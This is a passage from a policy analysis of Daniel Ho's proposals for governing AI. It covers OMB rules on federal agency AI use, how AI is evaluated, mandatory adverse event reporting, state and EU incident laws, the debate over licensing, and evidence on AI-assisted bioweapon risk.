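The new exemptions covered AI used solely to deal with fraud or cybersecurity incidents or to conduct criminal investigations. A Chief AI Officer could also waive the opt-out if the human alternative would be less fair or would cause the agency undue hardship. OMB softened another rule that the letter had criticized, which had required agencies to consider dropping a tool after any negative feedback. Agencies now had to stop using a tool only if they concluded that it would do more harm than good.

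The letter may well have contributed to these changes, but OMB received 208 submissions and did not say whose arguments persuaded it. Goodloe and another industry witness, Ross Nodurft, had asked for clearer definitions at the hearing where Ho testified.

Civil liberties groups had wanted stronger protection. In its *Comments on OMB 2023 0020 Draft Guidance for Agency Use of AI* (2023), the Center for Democracy & Technology called the safeguards, including opt-outs, essential. After the final memo came out, the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued in *OMB Finalizes Long Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use* for covering more than systems that serve as a "principal basis" for a decision. The narrower wording leaves a gap because an official could rely heavily on a risk score while insisting that it was only one factor, and the person affected would find that hard to disprove.

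### Whether an agency needs AI at all

Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center who testified alongside Ho, thought agencies should first ask whether to use AI at all. "AI is often a hammer in search of a nail," she told the subcommittee, according to the transcript from the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability. For high-risk uses, she proposed that an agency should at minimum have to determine whether AI works better than spending the same amount on improving the current system. It would also have to measure more than efficiency and look for bias under real conditions.

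The food-benefit figures show why her question matters. In 2023, 15 percent of the notices to households were unclear or not specific enough, and 4 percent lacked required wording. A state could fix many of these notices by rewriting its form letters. AI might help reduce wrong decisions, but so might more caseworkers or better training, and Ho's figure cannot show which would work best.

OMB's requirements partly met Chowdhury's standard. In its draft, OMB had already told agencies to show that AI suited the task, and not to use it unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks. Some commenters wanted agencies to document the benefit compared with non-AI options. OMB replied that its existing language on choosing AI for suitable tasks addressed this, and did not add a test of equal spending.

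Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, worried instead that agencies would adopt AI too slowly. He told the subcommittee that this was a greater risk than adopting it, and that Biden's order might slow agencies down by focusing on hypothetical harms. He said AI would increase the government's workload whether or not agencies used it. For example, a surge in drug discovery could overwhelm regulators, and activists could use AI to submit floods of well-written comments that agencies must read and answer. He wanted Congress to find out which federal jobs AI could automate or assist, and to pay for faster modernization.

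Hammond was right that AI use outside agencies can create work for them. His examples of old technology are less convincing as a case for AI, because the agencies he described needed new conventional software first. He cited unemployment offices that failed during the pandemic because their computer systems were 50 or 60 years old, and a central tax file dating from the Kennedy administration.

Ho's position was between the two. He shared Hammond's impatience with slow procedures, but he also wanted real-world tests and enough in-house staff to run them. His proposals therefore depended more on hiring than Hammond's did, because an agency cannot match its safeguards to a tool's risk unless someone there understands the tool.

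### The rules from April 2025

The Trump administration's replacement memo, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), moved policy toward Hammond's position and settled the opt-out dispute largely in Ho's favor. OMB dropped the general right to opt out. Only people in a pilot may get that choice, "when possible". Agencies must still offer human review and an appeal where appropriate, and can use their existing procedures for this, as requested in the letter. OMB also told agencies to keep safeguards proportionate to the expected risk.

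OMB also narrowed the range of AI uses that need extra safeguards, which it now calls "high-impact". It presumes that a listed use is high-impact only if the AI serves as a principal basis for a decision or action. In 2024, the AI only had to significantly influence the outcome. The new wording would probably exempt most of the back-office tools in Ho's letter from the extra requirements, including some summarizing tools that could do real damage.

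OMB strongly encouraged agencies to recruit, train and keep technical people, and told them to track the expertise they lacked. But it asked recruiters to focus on candidates who had already built and run AI systems in demanding settings, which favors experienced engineers over the new graduates whom Ho hoped to bring in through universities. The memo also provided no money or new jobs, so it could not close the gap he had described on its own.

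The procurement advice changed less. Agencies should still protect their data, avoid dependence on a single vendor and keep testing products after buying them, all of which Ho had supported. The main addition was a preference for AI developed and produced in the United States.

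## Evaluating AI, reporting its harms and the case against licensing

Ho wanted agencies to match their safeguards to a tool's risk, which they can do only if they know what the risk is. He thought they should find out by testing AI against their existing methods, and that companies should have to tell the government when AI causes harm. He wanted this evidence to guide regulation, and he opposed requiring developers to get a license.

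### Comparing AI with existing practice

In its Year 1 report, NAIAC proposed a pilot program in which at least three agencies would adopt NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding and managing the risks of AI, and report within a year on what they had learned. Ho also wants agencies to compare AI with existing practice. For example, a tool that gets 10% of benefit claims wrong is an improvement if caseworkers get 20% wrong, but not if they get 5% wrong.

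Ho developed the argument with two RegLab colleagues in *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal 2026), which discusses four common ways of assessing AI: benchmarks (standard tests that produce a score), red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), impact assessments and audits. None of these uses a control group, so none can show what difference a system made. A benchmark may show that a tool is good at recognizing a disease, but whether a hospital using it misdiagnoses fewer patients also depends on whether doctors follow its advice and how it fits into their work. Ho and colleagues would therefore add pilots and randomized trials, in which some cases or offices get the tool and others do not.

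Trials take time, and a vendor may replace the model before one ends. This is a reason to keep measuring after the trial, as they also recommend. They found a gap in measurement at the Social Security Administration, the source of Ho's best example of useful AI. The agency's performance plan set a target of 215 days for processing initial disability claims and stressed automation as a way to cut the backlog, but it included almost nothing about how the agency would check the accuracy of the automated steps.

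Ho's warning to senators about medical devices drew on *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (2021), in which Eric Wu, Ho and four colleagues read the public summaries for 130 AI devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between January 2015 and December 2020. For 93 devices, the summaries reported no testing at more than one site. Only 41 summaries gave the number of sites, and 12 of those listed one or two. For 126 devices, the only studies were retrospective, using data from past patients. Companies may have done more testing than the summaries mention. But when the researchers trained their own models to spot collapsed lungs using X-rays from one hospital, the models performed worse on X-rays from others.

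Buyers can also sign away the right to test AI products. Ho and colleagues describe an AI startup that offered its product to a prominent law school under a contract forbidding any "test or review". The school got the clause removed at the last minute. A federal agency could hardly accept such a term for a high-stakes tool today, because OMB requires agencies to test such tools and keep monitoring them.

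Ho has also studied outside auditors, because an organization that tests its own product has a reason to go easy on it. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Ho and two colleagues compared audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental regulation. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make AI developers accountable. An audit's effect depends largely on who chooses and pays the auditors, how much of the system they can see, and whether anyone has to act on what they find.

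### The AI Safety Institute

In December 2023, NAIAC recommended an AI Safety Institute inside NIST to improve methods for measuring and evaluating AI. NAIAC's *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023) also suggested an auditing framework and a "safe harbor" or "test bed" where companies could share information about adverse events. The Biden administration had announced the institute the month before, so the committee could influence only the institute's work. NAIAC nevertheless listed the recommendation as implemented by the White House.

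NAIAC's *AI Safety* (2024), which drew on a day of expert panels that March, treated AI as part of a larger system that includes the people and organizations using it. NIST tested this approach in a pilot called ARIA, which Ho and colleagues describe. The pilot subjected seven applications to model tests, red-teaming by 51 people and field tests by 19 more, and experts then annotated the results. Testers and experts often disagreed. For one application, field testers rated the risk of invalid output at 5.00 out of 10 and experts rated it at 3.58, so using only one group would have changed the result.

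The institute had a budget of $10 million in fiscal year 2024. In January 2025, the committee's draft advice to the Trump administration called for more money for NIST and the institute, according to Akin Gump. That June, the Commerce Secretary renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus to competitiveness and national security. The center still evaluates models, particularly foreign ones, but Ho and colleagues found no public evidence that it was continuing ARIA.

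### How adverse event reporting would work

Even good testing misses problems that appear only when many people use a system in ways its developer did not expect. NAIAC recommended in November 2023 that the government pilot a reporting system, and Ho asked the House for a mandatory one a few weeks later. In his written testimony, he mentioned the proposed pilot only in a footnote.

Neither document gave much detail, but a later paper that Ho co-wrote does. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared the rules of 11 systems, including those for drugs, vaccines, aviation, cars and cybersecurity.

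They would require reports from the main AI developers, who know most about how their systems fail. Businesses that build on the models and ordinary users could report voluntarily. The FDA similarly requires medical device manufacturers to report problems but lets patients choose whether to. This approach goes further than NAIAC's pilot but not as far as Ho's testimony, which called for requiring "parties to disclose AI harms" without saying which parties.

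At first, developers would have to report only severe events, such as safety-critical failures, security breaches and malicious behavior by a model. The government could widen the list later. This would keep the number of reports manageable, but the initial list would probably exclude wrongful loan denials and biased hiring algorithms, two of the three examples of "very real" harms that Ho gave Congress. The third was malfunctioning self-driving cars. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that starting with severe events could direct scarce resources to more speculative harms. Reporting is also a poor way to find bias, because a rejected applicant rarely knows how the algorithm treated other applicants.

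Reports would go through existing channels where possible. For example, the FDA would receive reports about medical AI, and aviation reports would go to NASA's system for near misses. A central office could take in other reports and pass them to the right agency. Many of these agencies can already order recalls or take companies to court, so they may need information more than new powers. If reports revealed a harm that no agency could address, Congress would have evidence for a new law.

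An incident database would prevent little harm if nobody had the staff or authority to act on its reports. In healthcare, incident reporting works best when it leads to standard corrective steps, according to *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024).

Self-driving cars are the paper's clearest example of the whole process. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration required developers of automated driving systems to send it crash data within one day. Its staff could then look for a software fault behind several crashes and seek a recall before it caused more. Since every car in a fleet may run the same software, one report can expose a danger in hundreds of vehicles.

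A case that Ho cited to the House also shows that mandatory reporting needs regulators who can check what companies send them. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car knocked her into its path, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software. But it had left the dragging out of its first reports to the agency, which fined the company $1.5 million in 2024.

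### What reports cannot show

The biggest weakness is under-reporting, because a company that admits a failure may face lawsuits, bad publicity and closer attention from regulators. Gailmard and colleagues suggest exempting companies from punishment if they report promptly and were not willfully negligent. Aviation's near-miss reporting system offers pilots confidentiality and some immunity, which has improved safety culture. But broad immunity would make it harder for injured people to get compensation, so a reporting system for AI would need to limit the protection companies get from reporting.

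The number of reports is also hard to interpret without the number of uses. If one chatbot generates 500 reports from 100 million conversations and another generates 100 from 5 million, the second has a fifth as many reports but four times the rate. Developers hold the usage figures, so a reporting law would need to cover those too.

Even a true report may not establish what caused the harm. If a patient dies after a doctor follows an AI system's advice, the cause could be the model, the hospital's software, the doctor or the disease. An agency would have to investigate, and too many vague or trivial reports could make the serious ones hard to find. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) says reporting systems need not require large new agencies or massive spending. That may be true of collecting reports, but investigating them takes technical staff, which Ho says agencies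 lack.

Voluntary reporting needs less legislation, and the Federation of American Scientists proposed a voluntary national hub in June 2024. Company practice since then somewhat supports Ho's preference for a mandate. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* found no information on an OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents. Major developers had agreed to share information with one another about threats and dangerous capabilities, but it was unclear how they used the agreement. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports, much as Ho's paper does.

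### Reporting laws in the states and Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can report too. New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report.

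These laws resemble the narrow first stage of Gailmard and colleagues' plan. They focus on the most advanced models and extreme events, so they would not cover a bank's biased lending software. The European Union's AI Act covers more of the harms Ho described to the House. It requires makers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and lending, to report serious incidents, such as violations of fundamental rights. It also has a separate reporting duty for the most powerful general-purpose models.

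Ho was one of more than 20 contributors to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report recommended adverse event reporting, and California legislators drew on it for SB 53.

All of these laws can miss harm that begins inside a company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, points out that developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A system that collects reports only after public release would not cover that period, although a law can also require reports on internal use.

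### Ho's argument against licensing

On 16 May 2023, the day Ho testified to the Senate, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told another Senate panel that the government should license the most capable AI models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system that September. In December, Ho told the House that general-purpose "foundation models" should not be subject to licensing.

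He feared that if only a few well-equipped companies could get licenses, they would gain power and face less competition. Safety research would suffer because fewer outsiders could build and study models, and he thought "oversight by many" provided the best accountability. The government would also have less independent expertise to draw on and would fall further behind the companies in knowledge.

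The strength of these objections depends on what the license covers and requires. A license for every foundation model could shut out universities and small firms. If it applied only above a very high level of computing power or capability, it would mostly affect companies that already dominate the field, and researchers could keep studying smaller models. Ho's point about information is the weakest, because a regulator could require license holders to disclose information and allow outside access. Blumenthal and Hawley's proposal included incident reporting among its conditions, so Congress could adopt both licensing and incident reporting.

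His argument about the government's capacity is stronger. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), which Ho co-wrote, examined whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing were technically and institutionally feasible. A licensing agency would need to decide who was eligible and what tests a model had to pass. Setting this up would take months or even years, according to *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), Stanford HAI's brief on the paper. The FDA device study also supports this argument, since approval gives the public little information if the testing behind it is weak.

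But the brief also says that many of these concerns apply to registration, disclosure and auditing. Mandatory reporting also needs definitions, staff and enforcement. Reporting is easier to start on a small scale, which is a good reason to begin with it but does not show that it will be enough.

At the hearing, Samuel Hammond opposed making software developers ask permission, but called rules for models that could help produce biological agents or cyberweapons "a reasonable exception", according to the transcript from the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability. Ho's testimony did not make this distinction. The rules in Biden's order required companies to notify the government and share test results, but did not require them to get a license.

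### When a report would come too late

Ho's approach is weakest against harms that nobody can undo. Nobody can recall a virus that has started to spread, or a dangerous model that thousands of people have downloaded, the way a carmaker can recall a car. Near-miss reports help only if a near miss comes before the harm and someone recognizes it.

The history in Gailmard and colleagues' paper supports this objection. In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a drug that nobody had tested for safety. Congress responded in 1938 by making manufacturers show that a drug was safe before selling it. The FDA's reporting system, one of Ho's models for AI, therefore works alongside an approval process and catches problems that the process misses.

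How much this matters for AI depends largely on how likely the irreversible harms are. Ho told the House that some calls for regulation were based on "more speculative" risks, such as ChatGPT helping someone make a bioweapon. NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023) named bioweapons and cyberattacks among the dangers but recorded that members disagreed on whether such risks were catastrophic. In a separate statement the same month, the committee said that arguments about existential risk should not distract from existing harms.

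The evidence available then supported Ho. A 2023 RAND red-team study found that plans for a biological attack made with language models were no more viable than plans made with the internet alone. Ho and colleagues still cite the study in their 2026 article as an example of the limits of red-teaming. But it tested models from three years before that article and assessed plans rather than laboratory work.

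In a newer laboratory experiment, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave some of 153 novices access to AI models. They found no significant difference between novices with and without access in whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is better evidence that practical skill remains an obstacle, but it does not cover the models of late 2026 or people who already have training in biology.

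Developers now plan for this danger. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached its risk threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026 it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic was judging its own products, and a company may treat a model as dangerous as a precaution.

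Ho's description of AI-assisted bioweapons as "speculative" was reasonable in 2023, but by late 2026 it is too dismissive. Loan denials and car crashes are still easier to document. The evidence does not show that AI would let a novice build a bioweapon, but it is strong enough to justify testing the most capable models before release. A reporting system could not settle the question safely, because the clearest report would come only after an attack.

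### Congress in December 2026

Congress has enacted neither a general reporting system for AI harms nor a licensing regime. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for better responses to AI incidents and a center for sharing information about AI security threats. Gailmard and colleagues welcomed this as a start but thought it too limited. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that lets developers voluntarily share models with federal evaluators. According to the Hoover Institution, the order rules out any reading that would authorize mandatory licensing or advance approval.

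Some members of Congress want to go much further. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals in *The Strongest AI Bills Yet* (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Both proposals, along with Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

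Ho's fear that licensing would limit AI development to a few companies applies less directly to a system that approves individual models, because any developer could submit one. Small developers could still struggle with the cost, and the new regulator would need reliable tests and people able to run them.

Ho does not seem to have taken a public position on the MONITOR Act. In the 2025 paper, he and his co-authors still preferred to start with reporting, and warned that licensing needs upfront spending that a government short of money may not provide. His most recent work is a November 2026 brief, written with Danielle Sutton and Vera Lummis, on how agencies can evaluate AI tools in high-stakes public services.
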